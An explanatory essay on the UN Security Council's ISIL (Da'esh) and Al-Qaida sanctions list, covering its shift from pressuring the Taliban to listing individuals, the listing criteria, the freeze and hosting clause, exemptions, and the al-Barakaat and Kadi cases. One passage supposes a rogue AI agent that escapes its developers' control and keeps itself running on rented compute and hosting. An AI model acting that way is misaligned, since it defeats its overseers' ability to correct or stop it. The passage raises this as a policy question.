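# From sanctioning governments that harbour suspects to listing individual facilitators and financiers

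## How a demand on the Taliban became a worldwide list of names

The ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions List is a register of people and organisations that a committee of the United Nations Security Council maintains. Every state must freeze the assets of anyone on it, refuse them entry or transit, and stop arms from reaching them. Officials and banks usually call it the 1267 list, after resolution 1267 of October 1999, although that resolution contained no list of terrorists. It imposed sanctions to make the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan, hand over Usama bin Laden, and the Council promised to lift them once the Taliban met this single demand. The Taliban did not surrender him. The sanctions continued without the demand, and since January 2002 they have applied to named persons wherever they are, with no condition that would end them if met.

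Both kinds of measure rest on Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Once the Council has determined under Article 39 that a threat to the peace exists, it may order states to break off trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations (Article 41), and if that falls short it may authorise force (Article 42). Most UN texts are recommendations, but these are orders. Under Article 25, every UN member agrees to carry out the Council's decisions, including members that have no seat on the Council and so no vote. A decision needs the votes of nine of the fifteen Council members, and none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) may vote against it. The Council cannot itself freeze an account or turn back a traveller, so it relies on states, which act through their banks, airlines and border police. The obligation therefore falls on states.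 According to the Argentine Foreign Ministry's *Sanctions Committee against EIIL (Daesh) and Al-Qaeda (1267, 1989 y 2253)*, all states must freeze the assets of listed persons "without delay".

A sanctions committee made up of the Council's fifteen members runs the sanctions from day to day. It normally decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Listing means adding a name to the committee's list, and delisting means removing it. The committee also rules on exemptions, reviews old entries and reports to the Council once a year, according to Security Council Report's *Fact Sheet on the 1267/1989/2253 Islamic State in Iraq and the Levant* (2024). A Monitoring Team of ten experts in New York supports the committee.

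### A demand with a deadline

By 1999 bin Laden had lived in Afghanistan for three years, and American prosecutors had indicted him for the bombings of the US embassies in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam in August 1998. The Taliban were what may be called a haven government: one that lets a wanted person, group or system operate from its territory and will not hand it over or shut it down. (Only three states recognised them as a government, but they held the ground, and that was what counted.)

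According to *Afghanistan*, Uppsala University's digest of UN resolutions on the country, the Council insisted that the Taliban close the terrorist training camps on their territory and demanded that they hand over bin Laden by 14 November 1999. He was to go to a country that had indicted him, or to one that would send him there or try him itself. When the deadline passed, states had to freeze Taliban funds and deny take-off and landing to aircraft that the Taliban owned, leased or operated, except for flights that met humanitarian needs or carried pilgrims to Mecca. Under the same resolution, both measures would end once the Secretary-General reported that the Taliban had handed bin Laden over.

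The UN had not yet sanctioned bin Laden himself. The freeze did not cover his money or his followers' money, because the Council aimed the sanctions at the people who could hand him over and left the case against him to the courts.

That changed in December 2000, when the Council adopted resolution 1333. It repeated its demand and tightened the sanctions, putting an arms embargo on Taliban-held territory, closing the offices of the Taliban and of Ariana Afghan Airlines abroad, and extending the flight ban to other carriers' aircraft. It also ordered a freeze on the funds of bin Laden and of individuals and entities associated with him, including Al-Qaida, and told the committee to keep an up-to-date list of them, which was the start of the list of terrorist suspects. Within weeks the committee was naming people, including Taliban officials. The UN Security Council's *Security Council Sanctions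 Committee Established Pursuant to Resolution 1988 (2011)* (2026) gives 31 January 2001 as the listing date of the Taliban's deputy minister of security.

The new freeze was still meant to put pressure on the Taliban. The measures in resolution 1333 ran for twelve months, after which the Council would decide whether the Taliban had complied and whether to renew them. The Council undertook to end them sooner if the Taliban gave up bin Laden, closed the camps and stopped sheltering terrorists. Enforcement also focused on Afghanistan's borders. In July 2001 the Council asked for a monitoring mechanism that would, among other things, help neighbouring states apply the sanctions. The mechanism's five-member monitoring group delivered its first report on 14 January 2002, after the Taliban had lost control of the country.

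### The tie to Afghanistan goes

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, an American-led coalition and its Afghan allies drove the Taliban from Kabul in November and from Kandahar in December. The Council's sanctions had been designed to coerce a government that had now lost power, but the Council chose to adapt them rather than let them lapse. Resolution 1390, adopted on 16 January 2002, ended the flight ban, let the ban on offices expire, kept the financial sanctions and added a travel ban. It also redirected the arms embargo, a change Uppsala University describes as a move from an entity in control of a territory to the listed individuals and entities.

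The freeze was already worldwide before resolution 1390. Under resolution 1333, a bank in any country had to freeze the account of anyone the committee named as an associate of bin Laden, and in the last months of 2001 the committee named many people outside Afghanistan. Resolution 1390 made no further demands of the Taliban, which removed the purpose that had tied those names to them. The Council promised to review the measures after twelve months, but the only outcomes it listed were continuing or improving them.

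The Council's other reasons for preferring to list names came mostly from its experience with Iraq. In August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council banned almost all trade with the country, and it kept most of that embargo in place until 2003. Saddam Hussein's government survived the embargo. Ordinary Iraqis lost wages, medicines and spare parts for water and sewage plants, and from 1996 they depended heavily on a programme under which Iraq sold oil to buy supplies under UN supervision. Two successive UN humanitarian coordinators in Baghdad resigned in protest, in 1998 and 2000. In August 1999, two months before resolution 1267, UNICEF published surveys, since discredited, in which the death rate of children under five in central and southern Iraq had more than doubled since the 1980s. Later surveys found no such rise, and in 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded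 that the Iraqi government had manipulated the data. But diplomats in 1999 had no reason to know this, and Iraqis were suffering hardship whatever the true death rate was.

Governments settled on targeted sanctions, which restrict the people responsible for a policy, or the goods they need, instead of a whole economy. The Council had already tried them on UNITA, the Angolan rebel movement, banning travel by its senior officials in 1997 and freezing their funds in 1998. Resolution 1267 was also targeted compared with the sanctions on Iraq, since Afghans could go on trading. Still, a ban on the national airline affects everyone who needs to fly or to receive medicine by air, whereas a freeze on one man's bank account directly affects only him, though it also harms any family he supports.

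The humanitarian case explains why the Council wanted narrower sanctions, but not why it dropped the demand. The fall of the Taliban is a better explanation for that. Al-Qaida's surviving members and supporters were scattered across many countries, and most of those countries' governments were hunting them. The Council had no government left to press for harbouring them, so it targeted the people and their supplies directly.

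### Two lists, and a new name

For nine years the Taliban and Al-Qaida shared one list. This became awkward when the Afghan government and its backers began to seek a settlement with the Taliban, whose envoys could hardly negotiate abroad under a travel ban meant for Al-Qaida. On 17 June 2011 the Council split the regime in two. Resolution 1988 created a separate list for the Taliban and those who, with them, threaten the peace, stability and security of Afghanistan. Resolution 1989 left the original committee with a list for Al-Qaida and its associates alone. About six weeks earlier, American forces in Pakistan had killed bin Laden, whose surrender resolution 1267 was meant to secure. The 1267 sanctions had carried no demand since 2002, so the Council could renew them after his death without mentioning one.

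The Taliban list kept part of the older approach. In resolution 1988 the Council said that renouncing violence, breaking with Al-Qaida and accepting the Afghan constitution would count in favour of removing listed Taliban. The Taliban discarded that constitution after they retook Kabul in August 2021. Their list remains in force, now under resolution 2816 (2026). A UN Security Council release shows that when the committee amended five entries on 30 July 2026, it recorded passports that the authorities in Kabul had issued to men first listed in early 2001. These men were in government when they were listed, and were still on the list when the Taliban returned to power after twenty years.

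On the Al-Qaida side, the Council changed the list's scope to deal with ISIL, the group that also calls itself Islamic State. ISIL grew out of Al-Qaida in Iraq and was listed under that entry, but Al-Qaida's leaders disowned it in February 2014. A list of people associated with Al-Qaida was a poor fit for a group at war with Al-Qaida's own branch in Syria. Uppsala University's *Al-Qaida list* describes how later resolutions addressed this. In 2014 the Council expressly named ISIL among the groups whose associates states must sanction, and that August the Council itself added people to the list in an annex to a resolution. In February 2015 it told states to report within 30 days any seizure of oil going to or from ISIL. In December 2015, resolution 2253 renamed the list and made association with ISIL a ground for listing in its own right.

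Resolution 2734 of June 2024 is the text now in force. Its first paragraph restates the assets freeze, the travel ban and the arms embargo. The resolution ends the Monitoring Team's mandate in June 2027 but sets no expiry date for the freeze.

| Resolution | Whom the sanctions hit | What the Council demanded of them | Where the measures applied | What would end them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1267 (1999) | The Taliban | Surrender bin Laden; close the camps | Taliban aircraft and funds in any state | A report that the Taliban had surrendered him |
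| 1333 (2000) | The Taliban; bin Laden and his named associates | The same | Flights and arms: Taliban-held Afghanistan. Freeze: any state | Compliance by the Taliban, or a decision not to renew after twelve months |
| 1390 (2002) | Bin Laden, Al-Qaida, the Taliban and their associates | Nothing | Any state | No general condition; names come off singly |
| 1988 (2011) | Persons associated with the Taliban in threatening Afghanistan | No collective demand; conditions for each person's removal | Any state | Names come off singly |
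| 1989 (2011) | Al-Qaida and its associates | Nothing | Any state | Names come off singly |
| 2253 (2015) | ISIL, Al-Qaida and their associates | Nothing | Any state | Names come off singly |
| 2734 (2024) | The same | Nothing | Any state | Names come off singly |

The change comes in the third row. Each earlier resolution required the Taliban to do something and required all other states to put pressure on them until they did. From 2002, the resolutions set out only what states must do about listed persons, and require nothing of the listed persons themselves.

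A list works differently from the 1999 sanctions, which the Taliban could have ended for everyone with one act. If they refused, the Council could only wait or tighten the sanctions. A list requires nothing from whoever is sheltering the wanted person, and it can reach people whom a demand on a government does not. These include facilitators, who supply a wanted actor with services, goods or access without leading it or carrying out its attacks, and financiers, who are facilitators whose contribution is money or the means of moving it. But a listed person has no single act that would end the sanctions against him. He can ask for removal, and since 2009 an independent Ombudsperson has examined such requests, but his name stays on the list until someone decides on his case.

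Names can stay on the list for years after a person's death. On 21 May 2026 the committee removed seven people, and the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries* (2026) reprints their entries. Six include a note that the person was dead or reportedly dead. One of the six, an Al-Qaida courier and facilitator better known as Hassan Ghul, was listed in March 2012 and, according to his entry, killed by a drone strike that October. His name stayed on the list for more than thirteen years afterwards. Another, Maulana Fazlullah, who commanded the Pakistani Taliban, had been dead for almost eight years. The seventh entry, for Abdul Rehman Makki, has no such note, though Pakistani media had reported his death in December 2024. Removals like these keep the list up to date and are not evidence that the seven people changed their conduct.

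### The list now

In November 2025 the list held 252 individuals and 89 entities. Few have been added since. On 26 March 2026 the committee added Sami Jasim al-Jaburi, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry* (2026). Iraq had announced his capture in 2021 and described him as the man in charge of ISIL's finances. A second UN Security Council release that day added Abd el Hamid al-Khatouni. Four days later the committee listed Hamidah Nabaggala, a Ugandan. Her entry describes her as a mediator in financing channels for ISIL in Central Africa and notes a charge of financing a bombing in Kampala in 2021. This makes her a financier in the sense used here, and the entry does not say that she led or fought for the group. In July the committee corrected her date of birth by seven years, according to the UN Security Council's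 *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends One Entry* (2026), which matters to banks that have to tell her apart from other people with the same name.

The most striking removals came in November 2025, when the Council adopted resolution 2799 and took Syria's transitional president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, and his interior minister, Anas Khattab, off the list. Under the name Abu Mohammed al-Jawlani, al-Sharaa had led the Al-Nusrah Front, once Al-Qaida's Syrian branch. He later led its successor, Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), whose forces took Damascus in December 2024. Delegates widely welcomed the removals as a help to Syria's economic recovery, according to a notice from Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board, *ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Regime*. The Council made the decision itself instead of leaving it to the committee, where any one of the fifteen members can stop a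 removal. A resolution passes with nine votes if no permanent member vetoes it. Fourteen members voted for this one and China abstained.

His organisation, HTS, was still listed, but only as an alias of the Al-Nusrah Front. On 27 February 2026 the committee deleted the Front's whole entry, with all its aliases. The UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2026) reprints the entry as it had stood, including the statement that the group "remains aligned with Al-Qaida". The committee gave no reason for the removal.

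Removing a group from the list does not automatically remove people who were listed only because of their connection to it. Shafi al-Ajmi, a Kuwaiti whom the committee had listed in 2014 as a fundraiser for the Al-Nusrah Front, remained under sanctions for almost eight months after the group itself was delisted, as did two of its regional leaders. The committee removed all three on 24 October 2026 at the request of the state that had proposed the listings, according to the notice in Mr. Sanctions' *UNSC removes 3 from ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida sanctions* (2026), a post on a sanctions blog. Until then, banks worldwide had to freeze al-Ajmi's money, even though the group he was listed for raising funds for was free to receive them.

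The list now holds 245 individuals and 88 entities, if the committee made no other additions or removals and the November count already excluded the two Syrians. Much of the committee's work is revising existing entries. On 20 November 2026 it amended 81 of them, about a quarter of the list, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends 81 Entries* (2026).

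### A fugitive that is not a person

The choice between pressing a government and listing a fugitive's suppliers could also arise with a rogue AI agent, a system that acts outside the control of its developers and operators and keeps itself running. Such an agent needs processors (compute), usually rented in data centres. It probably also needs rented servers to keep its programs and data online (hosting), and some way to pay for both. If the agent ran in a country whose government would not shut it down, other states could press that government, as the Council pressed the Taliban in 1999, or they could list the companies and people who provide the agent with compute, hosting and payments, wherever those suppliers are. Would listing the suppliers work better than pressing the government?

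## Who can be listed and what a listing forbids

The committee may list a supplier only if he is "associated with" ISIL or Al-Qaida. For the first few years the Council used that phrase without defining it, so neither states that wanted to list a banker nor bankers who wanted to stay off the list could tell what conduct qualified. Resolution 1617 defined the phrase in July 2005, and the Council has repeated that definition, with small changes, ever since.

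### What counts as association

The version in force is in resolution 2734. The United States wrote the draft, which the UN Security Council published as *United States of America* (2024) and then adopted. Under its second paragraph, the following conduct shows that a person, group or company is associated with ISIL or Al-Qaida:

- taking part in financing, planning, facilitating, preparing or perpetrating acts or activities;
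- supplying, selling or transferring arms and related materiel;
- recruiting;
- "otherwise supporting" their acts or activities.

The person must have done this with the group, in its name, on its behalf or in support of it. "The group" includes any cell, affiliate, splinter group or derivative. Under a separate paragraph, the committee may list a company that an associated person owns or controls, directly or indirectly, even if the company has done nothing itself.

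Under the same paragraph, the committee can list anyone "otherwise supporting" an associated person. It can therefore list a man who funds ISIL and also someone who supports him. The text does not specify how many steps removed from the group a listed person may be. In 2005 the paragraph covered only companies and other bodies, but it now covers individuals too.

The first line of the definition puts financing and facilitating on the same level as planning and carrying out attacks. The supporter's motive is irrelevant. In the preamble to resolution 2734, the Council treats direct or indirect trade with ISIL, particularly in oil, as support that may lead to listing, even though an oil trader may care only about the price. The criteria also do not mention whether the supporter knew whom he was supporting, which matters a good deal for banks.

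In June 2024, in the latest change to the criteria for listing people tied to ISIL or Al-Qaida, the Council recognised that planning, directing or committing rape, enslavement or abduction may make someone eligible when these groups use such acts as a tactic of terrorism. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate for Ombudsperson, Monitoring Team of Sanctions Regime* (2024), Russia abstained because it feared diluting a counter-terrorism list, and insisted that sexual violence should not become a ground for listing on its own. China was satisfied that such acts count only under the existing criteria. A person with no tie to ISIL or Al-Qaida therefore cannot be put on this list for sexual violence.

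### From proposal to published entry

Any UN member may propose a name. In Malta, for example, the Sanctions Monitoring Board sends a proposal to the committee when it receives a report from the police or the intelligence services. The UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2023) set out the rest of the procedure. Before proposing a name, the state should, if it can, ask the countries where the person lives or holds citizenship for more information. It then fills in a standard form with whatever identifying details it has, such as full names, date and place of birth, passport numbers, addresses and photographs.

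The state submits a statement of case with the form, explaining how the person meets the criteria, his links to names already listed, and what sort of evidence the state has, such as intelligence, court records or his own admissions. The state may keep parts of the statement confidential. It may also ask the committee not to reveal that it made the proposal, so a listed person may never learn which government accused him.

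The chair circulates the proposal to the fifteen members, who have ten working days to respond. If nobody objects in that time, the committee adopts the listing without a vote, even if some members have no view on the case.

If a proposed listing meets an objection, a member may still take the matter to the Council. A member that wants more time can place a hold but must give a reason. Holds once lasted indefinitely. Under the current guidelines, a hold normally expires after six months, or nine in extraordinary circumstances, and the name goes on the list unless a member has objected by then. In June 2022, China placed a hold on the proposal to list Abdul Rehman Makki, a Pakistani. The committee listed him the following January and removed him in May 2026.

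While the members consider a proposal, the Monitoring Team drafts a narrative summary, a short public statement of why the name was listed. It gives the date and grounds of the listing, the conduct that shows association, and the reference numbers of connected entries. The committee publishes the summary on the day it adds the name.

The UN secretariat then informs every government in a formal note. In a December 2024 note on amended entries, the UN Security Council (2024) struck through the old details and underlined the new ones so that officials could correct their copies. Within three working days the secretariat asks Interpol to issue a special notice and writes to the countries where the listed person lives or holds citizenship. Those countries must take "all possible measures" to tell him about the listing, the published reasons for it, and how to seek removal or an exemption. If the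 Ombudsperson has his address, she or he also writes to him.

The person learns of the listing only after it has taken effect. There is good reason for this, since a warning would let him empty his accounts, but it also means he cannot correct a mistake beforehand. The dispute over what he could do afterwards led to the Kadi cases.

### Why the committee needs no conviction

Under the guidelines, the committee can list someone without a criminal charge or conviction, because "the sanctions are intended to be preventive in nature". It decides whether the evidence shows an association, not whether the person committed a particular offence or how to punish him, as a criminal court would. The freeze does not change who owns the assets, so in principle the listed person regains access to them all when his name comes off the list.

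The standard of proof is also lower than for a criminal conviction. In resolution 2734 the Council urges states to apply financial sanctions on "reasonable grounds" or a "reasonable basis", without waiting for criminal proceedings. National law often separates sanctions from prosecution too. According to a UK government review of the law as it stood in 2014, the Treasury could freeze the assets of people it thought were involved in terrorism, at home or abroad, independently of the criminal process.

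There are practical reasons for this. Money can leave an account in minutes, while a trial takes years and needs a defendant in custody. Much of the evidence about terrorist finance is intelligence that governments will not produce in open court. A financier may also live in a country whose government does not want to prosecute him.

The preventive label also has a legal effect. Human rights law guarantees a person accused of a crime a trial and the presumption of innocence, but gives weaker protection to someone under a preventive order. The label's accuracy therefore matters, and it fits badly in two respects. First, the freeze has no end date, and someone who has been unable to use his own money for ten years may see little difference between the freeze and a fine. Second, one of the stated aims of freezing is deterrence. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF, 2009), the intergovernmental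 body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist finance, wrote that an effective freezing regime does "much more" than hold the money in an account on a given day. The first further benefit it named was deterring people not yet listed who might otherwise pay for terrorism, and the second was exposing money trails that lead to unknown cells. Following a money trail is prevention, but deterring others by making an example of someone is a traditional purpose of punishment.

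### The freeze, the travel ban and the arms embargo

The assets freeze requires states to freeze what the listed party already has, including property that others hold for it or at its direction. States must also make sure that their nationals, and anyone in their territory, do not make funds, financial assets or economic resources available to that party, "directly or indirectly".

Funds are money and financial claims of every sort, including cash, deposits, shares, bonds, insurance benefits and credit. The European Union carries out the UN list through the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 881/2002* (2002), which binds everyone in its member states. The regulation defines economic resources as assets of every kind, tangible or intangible, that are not funds but "can be used to obtain funds, goods or services". Examples include a lorry, a patent, a warehouse of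 dates and a plot of land.

The regulation defines freezing differently for funds and for economic resources. Freezing funds means preventing any dealing that would change their amount, location, ownership or character. This includes portfolio management, so a broker may not sell a listed client's shares even if their price is falling. Freezing economic resources means preventing their use to obtain funds, goods or services, for example by "selling, hiring or mortgaging them". A listed person can therefore keep living in their house but cannot rent it out or borrow against it.

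The European Court of Justice read "made available" broadly in the 2007 Möllendorf case, which concerned a land sale in Berlin. The owners had sold the land before the UN committee listed one of the buyers. The contract was valid and the buyers had paid, but the land registry had not yet recorded the transfer. The court held that the registry could not record it, because doing so would make an economic resource available to a listed person. The sellers, who had done nothing wrong, then faced a claim for the return of the price.

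The same court limited the meaning of "indirectly" in *M and Others* in 2010. The British Treasury had reasoned that a listed man benefited indirectly when his wife spent her social security benefits on food for the family. It therefore let her have the benefits only under a licence, which set conditions on how she drew the money and required her to report what she spent. The court disagreed because the freeze was meant to keep listed people from obtaining money that could support terrorism, and the man could not turn his share of a family meal into money. On this reading, a payment to someone close to a listed person is lawful unless it gives him something he could use or convert for that purpose.

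The Council itself has also clarified that the ban covers ransoms, "regardless of how or by whom the ransom is paid", so a family that pays ISIL to free a hostage is making funds available to it. The ban also covers the cost of a listed person's travel and lodging. But the Council lets states allow payments into a frozen account, as long as the money stays frozen.

Bin Laden's assets are still frozen. Before a state releases any of them, it must assure the committee that they will not reach a listed party or fund terrorism. Any one committee member can then block the release within thirty days.

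The travel ban requires states to keep listed individuals from entering or crossing their territory, but not to arrest them. In practice, the ban keeps a listed person where he is, which may be where he is safest. A state need not refuse entry to its own citizens or expel them, and it may admit a listed person for a judicial process, such as a trial.

The arms embargo prohibits the supply, sale or transfer of weapons, ammunition, military vehicles, paramilitary equipment and spare parts, whether from a state's territory, by its nationals abroad, or on ships and aircraft under its flag. It also covers "technical advice, assistance or training related to military activities". The other two measures do not explicitly mention expertise. Someone who advises a listed party on bookkeeping has arguably not provided an asset under the freeze, although this support may make him eligible for listing.

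### Internet hosting

Since resolution 1822 of June 2008, the UN Security Council has confirmed in successive resolutions that the freeze covers resources used for internet services. The current text applies it to financial and economic resources of every kind, including "those used for the provision of Internet hosting and related services", when they support ISIL, Al-Qaida or others on the list.

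Because of the clause, a company that knowingly rents server space to a listed group cannot easily claim that it has made no economic resource available. Without the clause, the company might have argued that it was providing something more like a service than an asset, since it still owns the server and the tenant only gets to use it for a month. A sympathiser who pays the group's hosting bill also falls under the prohibition, because he has provided funds for the group's benefit.

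The clause explains what the freeze applies to and creates no new prohibition. It does not order hosting companies to search their servers for terrorist material, or to take down what unlisted supporters publish. It also does not put the host on the list. A state would have to propose the company and show that it meets the criteria. The Council has not defined "related services". Domain registration, protection against cyberattacks and rented processing power seem to be natural examples, but no resolution mentions them.

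The clause also depends on the host knowing who its customer is. A bank has to verify identities before it opens an account, but many hosting companies have asked for little more than an email address and a working payment card, and a listed person can easily give a false name.

### Exemptions

A total freeze would leave a listed person unable to buy food, so since December 2002 the UN Security Council has let states release money for certain purposes. According to the Council's page on exemptions, basic expenses include food, rent or mortgage, medicine, taxes, insurance, public utilities, reasonable legal fees and the charges for holding the frozen funds. Anything else is an extraordinary expense.

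A state that intends to release money for basic expenses, such as rent, notifies the committee and may go ahead unless the committee decides against it within three working days. The guidelines count a decision as negative only if all fifteen members oppose the payment, so one member's support is enough for it to proceed. Extraordinary expenses require the agreement of all fifteen, so any member can block them.

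Travel exemptions follow the committee's usual procedure, so a single objection also blocks a request. The request should arrive at least fifteen working days before departure and include the trip's purpose, full itinerary, flight numbers and any spending. The countries of transit and destination must agree. Syria's President al-Sharaa needed such an exemption to travel abroad, including for his visit to the UN General Assembly in New York in September 2025, until the Council delisted him that November.

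In November 2025 the Council heard that the committee had received 32 requests for travel exemptions and approved 19. It had also received seven requests concerning the freeze, three of them for extraordinary expenses, and approved none of those three. Seven is a small number for a list that then held 252 people. Some of them are dead, in prison or hiding, and others may live on cash in places where nobody enforces the freeze. Some governments may also release money for groceries without telling the committee. The figures do not show how far each explanation applies, but they suggest that listed people do not routinely use the exemptions.

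In areas that a listed group controls, a charity may have to pay the group's road tolls or hire lorries from its supporters, and each payment risks making funds available to the group. In resolution 2664 of December 2022, the Council created a standing exception across its sanctions regimes. States are now "obliged to permit" such payments and supplies when they are necessary for the timely delivery of humanitarian assistance or for other activities that support basic human needs, according to HLS PILAC's *Res. 2664 Interpretive Note* (2023), from Harvard Law School's programme on international law and armed conflict. The exception also covers the processing of payments, which matters because charities rely on banks to transfer their money.

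The humanitarian exception applies only to certain organisations and people working with them. According to the wording reproduced in Harvard Law School's *Res. 2664 and Counterterrorism Measures* (2024), these include humanitarian organisations with observer status at the UN General Assembly, publicly funded charities that take part in UN response plans or appeals, and their employees, grantees and partners. For the 1267 list, the exception was originally set to expire after two years, but the Council continued it in December 2024. The United Nations reported that Switzerland's representative said at the time that aid must reach people whichever authorities control their territory. The exception lifts the freeze, but not the travel ban or the arms embargo. It does not cover private individuals who send money home to relatives, even if those relatives are hungry.

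People whom banks or border guards mistake for someone on the list need no exemption, because the sanctions were not meant for them. According to the UN Security Council's instructions on mistaken identity, they can complain to a focal point in the UN secretariat, as can people who still face obstacles after being removed from the list.

### Who has to obey

A UN resolution binds a bank only once it has been made part of the law that applies to the bank. EU regulations bind firms directly, while other countries pass their own sanctions laws and tell businesses about each change. The Isle of Man Government, for example, tells financial firms to check whether they hold accounts or other funds for a listed party, freeze any they find, stop providing the party with financial services, and report to the island's sanctions officer. A firm needs a licence to do otherwise.

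Neither the committee nor its ten experts can inspect a bank, so everything after the committee's decision depends on national law and on how seriously a government enforces it. In resolution 2734 the Council expresses "increasing concern about the lack of implementation" of its earlier resolutions and about states reporting so little.

A second set of sanctions operates alongside the list. On 28 September 2001, less than three weeks after the attacks in the United States, the Council adopted resolution 1373, which requires every state to freeze the assets of people who commit, attempt, take part in or facilitate terrorist acts, but did not name any. The *UN Designation Report Country Analysis Paper* (2023) by Tech Against Terrorism, which helps technology companies deal with terrorist use of their services, calls this a "parallel regime" under which many states keep national lists. HM Treasury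 publishes the United Kingdom's. FATF's standard, set out in *Recommendation 6* on the website of its Caribbean counterpart, CFATF, requires countries to act against both the people on the Council's list and those designated under resolution 1373.

| | The 1267 list | National lists under resolution 1373 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the names | A committee of fifteen states | Each state, under its own law |
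| Who is eligible | ISIL, Al-Qaida and their associates | Anyone the state finds to be involved in terrorism |
| Who can block a name | Any committee member | Nobody outside the state |
| Where it binds | Every UN member | The listing state, and others that choose to follow |
| What it forbids | Holding or receiving assets, travel, arms | Holding or receiving assets; other measures vary |
| Who reviews it | The Ombudsperson | National courts, where the law allows |

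The Council has never defined terrorism for the purposes of resolution 1373, so each state applies its own definition. A government can therefore act against groups that the Council's members could never agree on. The United States, for instance, lists Hamas and Hezbollah, though neither is on the 1267 list. An authoritarian government can also list its critics and present this as compliance with a UN resolution.

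A national list also applies only within the country that made it unless other governments cooperate. A state can ask another to freeze a suspect's assets, and the UN's Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate keeps a database of officials to contact about such requests. But the state that receives the request decides whether the evidence is good enough. The United States can also put pressure on foreign firms by threatening secondary sanctions against those that deal with a listed party. A UN listing of a supplier requires agreement among fifteen governments and then applies everywhere. National listing can be much quicker, but the supplier may still have customers and bank accounts in neighbouring countries.

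### An ISIL officer, a remittance company and a bank

The committee listed Abd el Hamid al-Khatouni on 26 March 2026. The UN Security Council describes him as a senior leader of ISIL who served as "its financial management officer", a role that clearly counts as participation in financing under the definitions. As an insider, he is not a facilitator in the sense used here, but the criteria apply equally to insiders and outside suppliers.

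It was already illegal to pay al-Khatouni on ISIL's behalf, since ISIL is on the list. His own listing also bans paying him for anything else, including wages or the price of a second-hand car. That ban is hard to enforce because his entry gives a date of birth, his mother's name and one alias, but no passport or identity number, and the only address is "Iraq". The UN Security Council's entry for Sami Jasim al-Jaburi, listed the same day, is much fuller. It records a Syrian identity card in the name of Mustafa Adnan al-Aziz and a Turkish residency card, with its number, in a variant of the same name. A bank in Istanbul could search for those details, but to find al-Khatouni it would have to rely on his name and date of birth, and on his having used the real ones.

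The al-Barakaat case was much harder. Al-Barakaat was the largest money transfer company in Somalia, where the banks had collapsed along with the state in 1991. Somalis in Minneapolis, Stockholm or Dubai handed cash to one of its agents, and another agent paid their relatives in Somalia, often within a day. The company also ran a telephone network. On 7 November 2001 the United States froze its assets and raided its American offices. Officials said it skimmed money from its customers' transfers and sent millions of dollars a year to Al-Qaida. Two days later the committee put the al-Barakaat network on the UN list.

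In 2004 the staff of the 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry into the attacks, published a study of terrorist financing with a chapter on the case. FBI agents had gone to the United Arab Emirates, where the company had its headquarters, to interview its founder, Ahmed Nur Ali Jim'ale, and examine its financial records. They could not substantiate any link with terrorism. This does not prove that no link existed, but the accusation was specific and concerned a regular flow of large sums, which one would expect to find in a company's accounts.

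Much of the harm fell on Somali customers. Transfers in progress stopped, and depositors could not reach their savings. The BBC reported that month that international carriers had cut off al-Barakaat's telephone business and that Somalia's only internet company had closed, which left many people unable even to ring their relatives to ask whether money had arrived. Rival companies, above all Dahabshiil, took over much of the trade in the following months, so the wider collapse in remittances that aid officials feared did not last. This shift raises a difficulty for the theory behind the listing, because if some of the money really had been going to Al-Qaida, its senders could also have moved to a competitor.

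The committee removed some of the American and Swedish names in August 2002. Jim'ale stayed on the list until February 2012, more than ten years after he went on. At that point a separate UN committee for Somalia listed him over alleged support for the Islamist group al-Shabaab, then removed him in 2014.

A better definition of association would not have prevented any of this. If al-Barakaat had done what American officials alleged, it would easily have met the criteria of both 2005 and 2024, and its subsidiaries would have qualified through ownership. The committee did not check the evidence adequately. It listed the network within two days of the American announcement, a year before it adopted its first guidelines, and in the weeks after the attacks no member was keen to question Washington. Today it would have a statement of case and ten working days to consider the proposal. That would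 be an improvement, though members would still depend largely on what the proposing state chose to show them. Resolution 2664 would not have helped the customers either, because it protects certain organisations and does not cover people sending money home to relatives.

Even on the American account, most of al-Barakaat's agents and nearly all of its customers would have known nothing about the money's final destination. Banks are often in the same position. Suppose a listed person opens an account under a false name and sends 5,000 euros abroad, and the bank processes the payment without suspecting anything. The state should have prevented the transfer, whatever the bank knew. But the bank has not committed the crime that the Council requires every state to have in its law, which is the *wilful* provision of funds, with the intention or the knowledge that they will benefit terrorists.

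National sanctions law can be stricter. The British ban on dealing with bin Laden's assets applies to anyone who "knows, or has reasonable cause to suspect" whose assets they are (HM Treasury 2013, since updated). This covers a bank that never checked its customers against the list, because a competent bank would have found something to suspect. Since June 2022 the Treasury has also been able to fine a firm for a breach without showing that the firm knew or suspected anything. American civil penalties work the same way, but EU sanctions regulations usually excuse a firm that neither knew nor had reasonable cause to suspect.

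Almost everywhere, once the bank finds out, it must freeze what is left in the account and report it. If it then made a second transfer, it would be doing so knowingly.

The criteria do not rule out the committee listing the bank for the first transfer, because they do not require knowledge and handling a payment may count as support. But a state would have to propose the listing and all fifteen members would have to let it pass. That is hard to imagine for a large European bank that made one mistake, though it was easier to imagine for a Somali money transfer company in November 2001.

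## The Kadi cases and the right to know and contest the reasons

Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman with large investments in Europe, was on the 1267 list for almost eleven years. The United States designated him a terrorist on 12 October 2001 and asked the UN committee to list him too, which the committee did five days later. The European Union then added his name to its regulation implementing the list and froze his assets in its member states. It gave him no reasons until October 2008. He sued in the EU's courts, and the four judgments that followed settled what the EU must tell a listed person and what it must be able to prove.

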